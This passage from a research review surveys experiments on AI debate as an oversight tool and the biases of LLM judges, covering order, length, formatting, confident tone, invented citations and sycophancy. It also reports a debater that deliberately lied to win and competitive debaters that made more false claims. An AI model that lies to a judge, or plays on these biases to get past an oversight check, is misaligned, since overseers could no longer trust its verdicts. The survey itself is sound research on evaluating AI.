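The same problem arises when models argue from memory, with no agreed text to search. Khan and colleagues point out that strong models may contain knowledge that no tool can easily cite or verify. They expect useful debates to rely on trusted sources, data or simulations, depending on the field.

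### When everyone sees the same material

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of different strength judged. On the tasks where the judge couldn't see the article, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, was more accurate with debate than with consultancy or no help. But every judge was most accurate when it read the article itself, so if the judge can have the source, providing it is better than having two debaters quote from it.

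On the tasks in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate again beat consultancy. Compared with answering alone, judging a debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging debates between copies of itself, which gave it little new information, and Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments. The two mid-strength judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are therefore the fairest test, and they gained little or nothing from debate.

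Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges' lack of training for debate may partly explain its weak results. Developers train models to answer questions directly, and reading a transcript of two opposed speeches is a less familiar task. Training judges for it might help, but they did not test this.

More encouragingly, they found that debate changed the kind of mistake the judge made. Their second analysis covered only cases where the arguing model defended the answer it would have chosen itself, which was right 84% of the time on these tasks. In consultancy, the judge tended to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. In debate, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often, but also rejected a few more right ones. The strongest judge's overall accuracy on these tasks was about the same in both formats. If the main concern is hallucinations, accepting fewer wrong answers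 may still be worth rejecting some right ones.

### Five pairings on code and grid puzzles

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied this trade in more detail and with newer models. They used proposer-critic debate, in which a strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. The same model, acting as the critic, then decides whether the solution is correct and explains why. The critic may agree with the proposer. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct.

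In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. This is fairer than the usual form of consultancy because the consultant isn't told to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. Elasky and colleagues also ran two shorter versions, one in which the judge sees only the solution and one in which it also sees the critic's opening.

The tasks had answers that a program could check. One set contained 976 competitive programming problems, whose solutions had to pass hidden tests. The other was ARC-AGI-2, with 120 puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, where every cell has to be right.

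The table compares debate with consultancy. A false acceptance here is a wrong solution that the judge passes, counted as a share of all verdicts. The last column is the critic's macro-F1 in classifying solutions minus that of a judge who sees only the solution, calculated from the published verdict counts.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Macro-F1 gain (points) | False acceptances, consultancy → debate | Critic minus judge (points) |
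|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | +19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | +16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | +12 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | −6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | +1 |

Debate helped in three pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two, although the tests there could have missed a gain of up to 3 to 5 points. Elasky and colleagues report gains of 7 to 16 points. The low end comes from the first pairing, which gained only 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test. In consultancy, where there is no critic, those instructions led the smaller Qwen judge to reject correct programs. Removing them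 raised its consultancy score from 0.69 to 0.77 and hardly changed its debate score, so 7.3 points is the safer estimate of what the critic added.

In the three successful pairings, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while false rejections changed by less than 3. Both the drop in false acceptances and the number that remain look larger as a share of wrong solutions only. The Qwen judge accepted about 61% of the wrong programs after consultancy and 33% after debate. The Gemini judge's rates were roughly 49% and 22%, and the Opus judge's rates for wrong grids were roughly 70% and 47%.

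For Opus, the measured benefit of debate depends on the baseline. When it saw only the solution, it wrongly rejected correct grids (21.0% of all verdicts) more often than it wrongly accepted bad ones (16.0%). A consultant's defence cut false rejections to 2.5% but raised false acceptances to 27.7%, because an explanation makes both right and wrong rules easier to believe. Debate brought false acceptances back down to 18.5%, still above the figure for the judge alone. For this judge, the critic mainly reversed the rise in false acceptances caused by the one-sided defence, while preserving most of the drop in false rejections.

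Debate's gain in accuracy did not come from giving the judge more text. On code, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second consultant with its own solution. Accuracy did not change significantly for the larger Qwen pairing and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

Rebuttals had no measurable effect either. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they read only the critic's opening or the full debate. With the Opus models, the opening-only version cost about $0.76 per puzzle, compared with $1.55 for the full debate. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round and three. Much of the original case for debate rests on the exchange, in which a liar has to defend the lie under attack, and these experiments give this argument little support. Rebuttals might still matter if debaters were trained to use them.

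### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between critic-judge pairings to two conditions. The critic must classify solutions better than the judge does alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

The table supports the first condition. The critic was 12 to 19 points more accurate than the judge in the pairings where debate helped, and either barely ahead or behind in the others. Elasky and colleagues describe the gpt-oss gap as slightly negative, but the counts put the critic at about 0.73 and the judge at 0.79, a gap of about 6 points, so the judge had nothing to gain from listening to the critic.

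Whether debate improves a judge's accuracy depends on how the critic compares with the judge. In all five pairings, the debaters' model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, but two of the pairings gained nothing from debate, so that advantage alone was not enough.

The best evidence for this condition comes from replacing the judge. Elasky and colleagues kept the debates from the first pairing but replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model that had debated. The new judge scored 0.80 from the solution alone, compared with 0.66 for the old one. Its score after a debate was 0.84, almost the same as before. Debate's gain over consultancy therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, and to a statistically insignificant 1.9 with the simpler prompt. The better judge could find on its own most of what the critic had told the weaker one.

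To test the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether each judge had done its own checking. In the three successful pairings, the judges had done so in 91% to 100% of the sampled verdicts after a full debate. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% after consultancy but only 31% after debate, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. After a critic had spoken, these two judges tended to report what both sides had said and pick a side.

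Debate helped the Qwen judge catch an error in a programming problem that asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program ruled out totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, when one root has all the other nodes as its children. Working alone, the judge retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. After the critic explained the lower limit, the judge tested this claim with three nodes and a total of 3, saw that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

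In the other case, a program printed 4 for an input of 0 when the right output was 1. The critic pointed to that input but misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. The judge had hallucinated that rule and used it to dismiss a valid objection, with a stated confidence of 0.99.

Critics also hallucinate, and this led them to reject correct solutions in 3.0% to 10.7% of the code debates, usually after simulating the program incorrectly, and in under 2% of the ARC-AGI-2 debates. A false rule about a grid is easier to expose because the judge can check it against several worked examples, whereas a judge that cannot run a program may be convinced by a false account of how it runs.

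More often, the critic approved a wrong solution (7% to 20% of debates). It typically adopted the proposer's approach and checked the solution against that approach instead of against the problem. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores after debate were within 3 points of the critic's own, so the judges probably missed many of the same errors as the critic.

The evidence for the two conditions is limited to five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues present the pattern as a well-supported hypothesis about their own experiments. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the results don't show whether the failure of one alone would be enough to make a debate unsuccessful. The successful pairings also contained the most capable models. Claude Opus reviewed the judges' behaviour, but no person checked its reviews, and one of the judges was itself a Claude Opus model.

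### An audit before deployment

Elasky and colleagues suggest testing whether the critic grades answers better than the judge, and whether the judge checks the critic's objections, before relying on a debate judge. The user first collects a small sample of answers from the intended task and establishes which are correct. The judge and the critic each grade the answers alone, and the user compares their macro-F1 scores. The user then reads some verdicts from trial debates to see whether the judge tests the critic's objections. If either condition fails, adding a debate is unlikely to help.

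The audit takes little effort and would have predicted all five results, though the idea for it came from those same results. It requires answers that someone has already graded correctly, but debate is meant for tasks where people struggle to grade answers. An auditor could use easier questions from the same field, but a critic's lead on those might not hold on harder ones. A small sample will also reveal only a large advantage. With 120 puzzles, the 95% confidence interval for the Gemini pairing's gain ran from 6 to 23 points.

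Faulty labels could also distort the audit. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, debate appeared to raise the judge's false acceptance rate from 30%, when the judge saw only the solution, to 90%. Elasky and colleagues traced this to the benchmark, where an automated review found problems in 57% of the tasks, such as ambiguous instructions or tests that rejected valid programs. In one task, the instructions implied a series of ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters and the judge followed the instructions, and the benchmark counted them as wrong.

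### Competitive and collaborative debate

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, tested a task closer to hallucination detection. They used RealMistake, a benchmark in which the judge decides whether an older language model's response contains an error. The responses come from three tasks: writing a mathematics problem that meets certain requirements, deciding whether evidence supports a claim, and deciding whether a factual question has an answer.

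Chen and colleagues compared three ways of arguing. In competitive debate, each debater defends an assigned verdict on the response and tries to convince the judge. In consensus debate, the models revise their views until they agree. In collaborative debate, which the researchers designed, the debaters start from different views but try to help the judge. They add missing evidence, concede good points, look for weaknesses in their own claims and state their confidence. A program checks whether their quotations match the source exactly.

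The table gives average scores over ten runs. The first model named in each pair is also the judge. The measure is F2, which counts missed errors more heavily than false alarms:

F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R)

where P is the share of flagged responses that really contain an error and R is the share of faulty responses that the judge flags. The scores are multiplied by 100.

| Debaters | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
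|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate did much worse than a single model in every pair. Collaborative debate did slightly better in three pairs and slightly worse in one, where GPT-4o-mini had a much weaker partner.

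F2 exaggerates the contrast between competitive and collaborative debate because it gives recall more weight than precision. For the evidence task, both measures can be calculated from the published scores for one run of the first pair. GPT-4o-mini alone caught 88% of the faulty responses, compared with 62% after competitive debate and 94% after collaborative debate. But 70% of the judge's flags were correct after competitive debate, compared with 66% for GPT-4o-mini alone and 63% after collaborative debate. Collaborative debate made the judge more likely to flag responses, which raised its F2 score. Competitive debate still made the judge worse at detecting errors, as it missed more than a third of the faulty responses.

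Elasky and colleagues found that a critic reduced false acceptances, and here an opponent increased them. Chen and colleagues offer a model of the judge that helps to explain why. The judge starts with some log-odds Λ₀ that the response contains an error, and each debater's message shifts them:

Λ = Λ₀ + l_A + l_B, where lᵢ = log [ p(mᵢ | error) / p(mᵢ | no error) ]

A message mᵢ is informative only if the debater's likelihood of sending it depends on whether the response is sound or faulty. A debater instructed to attack will attack either kind of response, so the attack alone is uninformative and l is close to zero. If a critic is allowed to agree with the response, its decision to object is evidence of a fault.

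Chen and colleagues prove that competition alone doesn't guarantee that debate will improve a judge's accuracy. Debaters have no reason to make their speeches informative if the judge ignores them, and the judge is right to ignore uninformative speeches, so neither side gains by changing alone. This is a worst case, and they accept that Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues found better outcomes. The proof also assumes that any debater can send any message without penalty or effort. Verified quotations break that assumption because a lying debater can't produce one that isn't in the source, which may be why competitive debate works on QuALITY.

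The proof that collaboration does at least as well is less impressive, because it assumes that the debaters try to give the judge as much information about the truth as possible. Prompting a model to do that doesn't ensure that it will.

The experiment also changed several things at once. The collaborative method skips the debate when both models already agree, while the competitive one debates every response. When Chen and colleagues made competitive debate skip these cases too, it improved but still scored below collaborative debate for every pair of models. Asking models to win also apparently made them hallucinate more. In the transcripts for responses where the models disagreed, competitive debaters made the largest share of claims that an independent rater marked as contradicted. They misread the task's requirements in their own favour and overstated their certainty.

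### Which tasks resemble hallucination detection

RealMistake's evidence task is the closest of these to a groundedness check, because the judge has the evidence and must decide whether the response interpreted it correctly. QuALITY also tests groundedness, with the source hidden from the judge, but it is easier in one respect because the judge knows that one of the two answers is correct. Someone checking a summary has no such guarantee and may have no alternative to compare a claim with.

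The tasks closest to judging truth about the world are RealMistake's questions about answerability and two datasets that Kenton and colleagues used, TruthfulQA and the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. Their main comparisons combine those two datasets with mathematics and logic, so we can't tell from the averages whether debate helps a judge with facts in particular.

The programming problems and grid puzzles are less like hallucination detection, because the judge is given everything it needs to settle a dispute and can trace the program or compare the grid with the examples. It can't check an invented court case or a false date this way. The finding that judges must check the critic's claims may well apply to hallucinations too, but the judge would need a source or a search tool to do so.

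A debater can argue for the right answer with false or unsupported claims, and scoring only the final verdict does not record them. In at least one of Michael and colleagues' debates, the debater defending the right answer deliberately lied because it seemed the best way to win. Elasky and colleagues saw something similar in trial debates on mathematics, where a proposer reached the right number using an unjustified step that the critic did not challenge.

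## Order, length and style biases in LLM judges

In a debate, one speech comes first, and one may be longer, sound more certain or cite more sources. If the judge responds to features like these, a debater can win with a false claim and no better evidence. To measure this, researchers change one irrelevant feature, keep the content the same, and count how many verdicts change. Most of these tests use pairs of chatbot answers, which are easier to edit than debates.

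### Order and length in MT-Bench

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, carried out one of the first systematic tests. They had GPT-3.5 write two answers to each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions. Three judges then compared each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. The main measure is consistency:

Consistency = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[v(Aᵢ, Bᵢ) = v(Bᵢ, Aᵢ)]

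N is the number of pairs, v(Aᵢ, Bᵢ) is the judge's verdict when answer A comes first, and v(Bᵢ, Aᵢ) is its verdict when answer B comes first. The bracket is 1 if the same answer wins both times or both verdicts are ties, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a judge compares ten pairs of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. It picks the same answer both times in six pairs, whichever answer comes first in three, and whichever comes second in one. Its consistency is 60%, and the three-to-one split suggests that it leans towards the first position, since random reversals would favour each position equally.

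GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of the pairs, favoured the first answer on 30% and favoured the second on 5%. GPT-3.5 was consistent on 46%. Claude-v1 was consistent on only 24% and favoured the first answer on 75%, partly because it preferred the name "Assistant A". Renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56%, and most of its remaining inconsistent verdicts favoured the second answer. The two answers in each pair were very similar, and sometimes even people could not tell which was better, so these figures mostly show how the judges chose between answers of similar quality.

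Zheng and colleagues tested length bias on 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then placed the reworded copy before the original, so a five-point list became a ten-point list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. All three judges correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical, so GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 could recognise duplicate answers even though they usually missed repetition within a single answer.

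### Twelve biases in newer judges

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, JudgeBiasBench, in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. It leaves out plain mistakes of knowledge or reasoning, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36.

The benchmark starts with pairs of answers with recorded human preferences. For seven style biases, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash add a feature, such as a confident tone, to the worse answer and weaken it in the better one, changing as little else as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the edited pairs, and the researchers dropped any pair in which it no longer agreed with the human preference. To test order and social pressure, they changed only the answers' positions or the text around them. For gender and race, they added a statement of identity to the better answer.

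The bias rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change:

BSR = Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ(original) = yᵢ and ŷᵢ(biased) ≠ yᵢ] / Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ(original) = yᵢ]

BSR stands for bias sensitivity rate, yᵢ is the answer people preferred, and the two ŷᵢ are the judge's choices before and after the change. If a judge is right on 80 of 100 pairs, and adding a citation to the worse answer reverses 12 of those 80 verdicts, its BSR is 12/80, or 15%.

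The table gives the rates in percent for six judges. Prometheus 7B is a small model that its developers trained specifically for judging.

| Change that favours the worse answer | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Kimi K2 | Qwen3-8B | Prometheus 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 11.2 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 13.0 | 41.2 | 51.2 |
| Cited authority | 3.1 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 12.9 | 62.5 |
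| Attractive formatting | 22.1 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 12.2 | 22.4 | 53.2 |
| Confident tone | 5.9 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 9.0 | 17.7 | 68.4 |
| Flattery of the user | 8.1 | 9.2 | 14.8 | 11.9 | 26.9 | 45.4 |
| Emotional tone | 5.5 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 10.6 | 51.4 |
| Specific-looking details | 1.7 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 12.5 | 68.6 |
| Claim that most people prefer it | 19.5 | 15.1 | 8.8 | 22.6 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| "Wait" and a pause for thought before it | 11.9 | 11.4 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 7.1 | 15.2 |
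| First position | 9.6 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 25.4 | 45.8 | 30.8 |
| Gender stated in the better answer | 10.3 | 8.9 | 18.9 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 27.8 |
| Race stated in the better answer | 12.7 | 13.7 | 25.5 | 16.9 | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| All twelve | 10.2 | 11.8 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 22.2 | 42.4 |

The four larger general-purpose models have similar overall rates but different weaknesses. Length reversed 30.5% of o4-mini's correct verdicts, nearly three times the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more sensitive to formatting. Prometheus had the highest overall rate of the 18 judges in the study, even though it was trained to judge.

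Accuracy on unedited pairs also predicts bias poorly. Zhou and colleagues tested reward models, which give an answer a score instead of a written verdict. Two of these, both built on Llama 3.1 8B, were each right on 83% of the unedited pairs, but one had a bias rate of 11.4% and the other 23.3%.

The bias rate can make a judge look worse than it is, because it ignores verdicts that change from wrong to right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 384 of its 3,777 correct verdicts, but the same edits also corrected 291 of its 727 wrong ones. Its accuracy across the twelve tests therefore fell by only about 2 points, from 84% to 82%. Accuracy fell by about 5 points for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, 10 for Qwen3-8B and 20 for Prometheus. Many of the stronger judges' reversals therefore seem to be close calls, while the edits clearly pushed the weaker judges towards the worse answer. These totals combine all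 twelve tests, so they could hide a strong effect of a single feature, such as length in o4-mini.

### Judges with no correction

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured bias in five judges before trying any remedy, using pairs of answers that should have been ties. The measure has a sign, which shows the direction of the preference:

b = P(judge prefers the answer with the feature) − P(judge prefers the other answer)

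If a judge reads 100 pairs of answers and picks the formatted answer 88 times and the plain one 12 times, its formatting bias is 0.88 − 0.12 = +0.76. A score of 0 means the judge favours neither.

To test for formatting bias, the judges compared an answer in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) with the same content in plain prose. They read each pair in both orders. To test for length bias, a model expanded answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. The judges also compared full answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length. In these pairs, the longer answer was better.

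| Judge | Formatting bias | Length bias | Preferred the full answer to the cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

Length bias differed by model family. Llama and both Gemini models chose the padded answer more often, Claude chose the shorter answer slightly more often, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. With only 50 expanded pairs and 25 cut ones, small differences between judges may be due to chance. The high scores in the last column show that a judge can favour a more complete answer and still reward padding that adds nothing.

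Formatting bias was larger for four of the five judges and was strongest on technical and factual questions. On factual questions, Claude chose the markdown version every time (+1.00), and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.90. On creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o preferred prose.

Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs themselves to check whether markdown might just be easier to read. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap supports calling the judges' preference a bias, but the two people agreed on only about half the pairs, so their average is a rough benchmark.

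Soumik also found almost no position bias, with scores of at most 0.04, but that test used identical answers, which even the 2023 judges correctly called ties. When the same five judges compared different answers from MT-Bench, order did affect their verdicts. Soumik ran each pair in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie, which raised the share of ties from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o and by 8 to 13 percentage points for the other four. The judges still showed little overall preference for either position. In a single reading, they chose the first answer in 53% to 55% of the verdicts that were not ties, compared with 52% for people.

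### Which biases favour false claims

Order bias favors a position regardless of whether the side in it is right, so it mostly makes a judge's verdicts inconsistent, unless one side regularly gets the better position. Suppose a judge reads 100 debates in both orders. It picks the right side both times in 60 of them, the wrong side both times in 10, and whichever side comes first in the other 30. Its accuracy will average 75% if the order is random, but it will be 60% if the false side always comes first and 90% if the true side always does.

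Length, formatting, tone and citations are a greater danger because a debater can choose them. Any debater can write at length and sound sure, but only a dishonest one can invent a source or an exact figure whenever it would help. In the TechCorp case, the false claim that cancelled orders cost $150 million may appeal to a judge partly because it is so specific.

The rates for cited authority, confident tone and specific-looking details are therefore the most relevant to hallucination. Among the four larger models, citing an authority reversed 3% to 11% of correct verdicts, a confident tone reversed 6% to 12%, and specific-looking details reversed 1% to 10%. All three rates exceeded 60% for Prometheus. The larger models resisted these cues fairly well, at least when comparing ordinary answers whose content they could often assess. A debate judge that cannot read the source has less evidence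 to check a confident citation against, so the effect could be larger in such debates, although JudgeBiasBench does not test this.

The benchmark also uses human preference as its standard of correctness. People may have marked an answer as worse because it was incomplete or unhelpful rather than false. The rates show that a superficial feature can outweigh a difference in quality, but they don't measure how often it leads a judge to accept an invented fact.

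### Biases in judging debates

Two studies from 2024 found that language models were biased when judging whole debates. One of them, *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on debates between people. GPT-3.5 tended to pick whichever verdict the prompt listed second, and changing the labels for the two sides also changed its verdicts. GPT-4 was sensitive to the labels, their position in the prompt and the order of the debate.

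In *Debatrix* (2024), GPT-4 judged 66 debates in the British Parliamentary format, where two opening teams speak before two closing teams. It never chose an opening team, and in 56 of the debates it chose the team that spoke last. If the four teams were equally good, a fair judge would choose each about 16 times. The researchers suspected position bias.

Khan and colleagues listed four biases in their LLM judges, which read debates about stories they could not see. The first was verbosity. Debaters allowed up to 300 words won more often than those limited to 100, and the judges sometimes rewarded longer arguments of lower quality. This test is less controlled than padding a list, because a longer speech can also contain more useful quotations.

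Khan and colleagues also found position bias. Swapping which answer was A and which was B, with the arguments unchanged, could change accuracy considerably, especially with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge. An early version of GPT-4 without chat training was so biased that it always chose A. GPT-4-Turbo was much steadier. It was usually less confident when a swap reversed its verdict, but this was not a reliable warning sign, because in 25% of cases the model reversed its verdict while remaining more than 98% confident.

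Those cases are part of a wider problem of overconfidence. The LLM judges gave their answers higher probabilities than their accuracy justified, whereas human judges were underconfident. Discarding uncertain verdicts worked well with human judges but is less effective when the judge assigns high probabilities to wrong answers.

The bias called sycophancy matters most for hallucination. The judges sometimes accepted quotations that the checker had marked as unverified, against the prompt's instructions. Unlike a preference for one position, this error directly helps a debater who fabricates evidence.

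### The advantage of speaking second

In a simultaneous debate, both sides write each round's speech without seeing the other's speech for that round. In a sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's latest argument before replying. Over three rounds, the second speaker can therefore answer all three of the first speaker's speeches, but the first speaker can't answer the second speaker's last one.

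*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) compared the two formats on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. Four models debated each other, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. In sequential debates, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. With 290 debates per pairing, about 162 wins (56%) would have been enough for significance.

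Carro and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the judge, but the second speaker may also have argued better because it had more to respond to. Researchers can't separate these explanations by swapping the order of the speeches, as they can in a simultaneous debate, because the replies would then come before the arguments they answer.

Another possible explanation is how the debaters got their sides. The first speaker chose a side after reading a description of a judge whose views were designed to conflict with its own. It often switched to the side this imaginary judge would prefer, and the second speaker had to take the other side. But the researchers told the real judge to be objective, and on average it chose the same side of a question in 86% of the sequential debates about it. First speakers may therefore have often chosen the side that the real judge found harder to accept. Since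 the questions had no correct answers, the experiment can't show whether the speaking order made the judge less accurate.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that judges favored the first speaker. They were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Many of those debates included deliberate attempts to exploit a bias, but the gap was wider in 72 debates without such attempts, at 75% and 32%. These last two figures average about 54%, only slightly better than guessing, so speaking order affected the verdict far more than which side was right.

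These results don't support a general rule about which speaking position judges favor. That may depend on the judge, the format and the kind of question, so a correction that assumes a first-speaker advantage could increase the bias of a judge that favors the second speaker. Anyone using a debate judge should measure which position it favors in the format they plan to use.

### Do the judge's reasons match its verdict?

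Judges usually explain their decisions, and an explanation might reveal that length or tone had influenced the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated*, tested this with five small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the tests, one language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary, so there was little difference to judge. The researchers then labelled one summary as coming from a language model and the other as coming from older summarising software.

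Depending on the condition, the judges saw no labels, correct labels, reversed labels, or credible-looking badges that carried no useful information. In a final condition, they first judged with reversed labels and then learned the correct ones. The summaries never changed, so the text could not explain any differences in the verdict between conditions. Tapwal and colleagues also compared explanations in cases where the verdict stayed the same, to see whether the labels had changed the stated reasons.

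With an ordinary prompt, the judges almost never called a tie, even without labels. They gave reasons for preferring one of two summaries with the same meaning. When given the correct labels, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. This shows that their first verdicts were fragile, but being told that the original labels were wrong may itself have prompted the changes.

The evidence that labels steered the verdicts is less clear. Tapwal and colleagues measured the share of movement in verdicts that went towards the outcome a label favoured. The share was 100% with correct labels and about zero with reversed ones. This measure doesn't reflect the size of the movement, so a tiny change can produce a score of 100%. The judges might also have moved towards the same outcome whenever they saw labels, correct or reversed.

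The explanations changed substantially even when the verdict did not. The study reports an average difference of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations written with and without labels, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for completely opposed. The formula is

δ(x, y) = (1 − cos(x, y)) / 2

where x and y are numerical representations of the two explanations and the cosine measures how closely they point in the same direction. A score of 0.75 would require a cosine of −0.5, meaning that the explanations pointed in broadly opposite directions. That is hard to believe of two short reviews of the same summaries. The paper also defines the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, and the reported figures would make more sense as that share.

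A judge's explanation can reflect padding or a confident tone even when neither changes its verdict. Researchers added redundant text to one summary, or made its wording more assertive without changing the facts. Each change moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the altered summary. But 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that matched the padding, such as praise for detail, and 48% to 67% used language that matched the confident tone. Some judges would probably have praised detail or precision without the edits, but the explanations credited the altered summary with these qualities even though the edit had added no facts. A judge's statement that it chose a speech for its detail is therefore weak evidence that the speech contained more information.

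Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made them more vulnerable to padding. It then changed 9% to 14% of verdicts, and 48% to 70% of the explanations used language that matched the padding. The study gives no confidence intervals. It covers only summaries and small judges, so stronger models might explain themselves more faithfully when they judge a debate.

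## The judge's prior beliefs and its preference for its own text

A judge may believe one of the two answers before the debate begins. If that answer is false, the debater defending the true answer has to persuade the judge to switch, while its opponent only has to prevent the switch.

### Why a false belief is the hard case

In the log-odds formula from Chen and colleagues, the debaters' messages in effect multiply the odds the judge started with. The judge in the TechCorp debate moved from 50% to 95% in favour of debater B, who said that the article did not contain the $150 million figure, so the arguments multiplied B's odds by 19. Suppose a second judge remembers that figure from its training data and gives B only a 10% chance at the start. The same arguments would leave it at 68%:

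(0.10 / 0.90) × 19 ≈ 2.1, and 2.1 / (1 + 2.1) ≈ 0.68

A judge that started at 2% would end at 28% and accept the invented figure.

This calculation assumes that a judge gives an argument the same weight whatever the judge already believes. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and credit information that fits an existing belief, would make the judge change its belief less than calculated.

Prior beliefs also make accuracy after a debate hard to interpret. A judge that knew the answer beforehand will usually be right afterwards, whatever the debate contributed. The change in accuracy is more informative:

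Δ = accuracy after − accuracy before = P(wrong → right) − P(right → wrong)

Both probabilities are shares of all verdicts. In the experiment described next, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% before the debate to 79% after it, while people's accuracy rose from 41% to 58%.

### One hundred claims about science and technology

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 items on 10 developments that many people doubt or have not heard of, including mirror-image molecules, laboratory nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Each development has a true and a false general statement. For supersonic aircraft, the true statement is that they exist, and the false one is that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. Each development also has 10 subtopics, each with a true and a false specific statement. For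 American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flight was not viable. Anyone who believes the false general statement is likely to choose the false specific one.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each item for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each had to argue from the general statement that matched its side, so the debater on the false side had to deny well-documented facts. In one debate, the truthful side cited Concorde's commercial service from 1976, and its opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The judges had no source to consult and no quotation checker, so these debates, unlike those about hidden stories, tested truth about the world.

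Each human judge, recruited online, read one debate or questioned one consultant. Beforehand, they chose between the two general statements. Those who chose the true one were classed as "grounded" and the rest as "erroneous". All the judges then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. At the end, they chose between the specific statements again.

Debate raised the accuracy of the 92 people who judged it from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), with 19 switching from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switching the other way. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, a larger increase than after debate (58 to 68).

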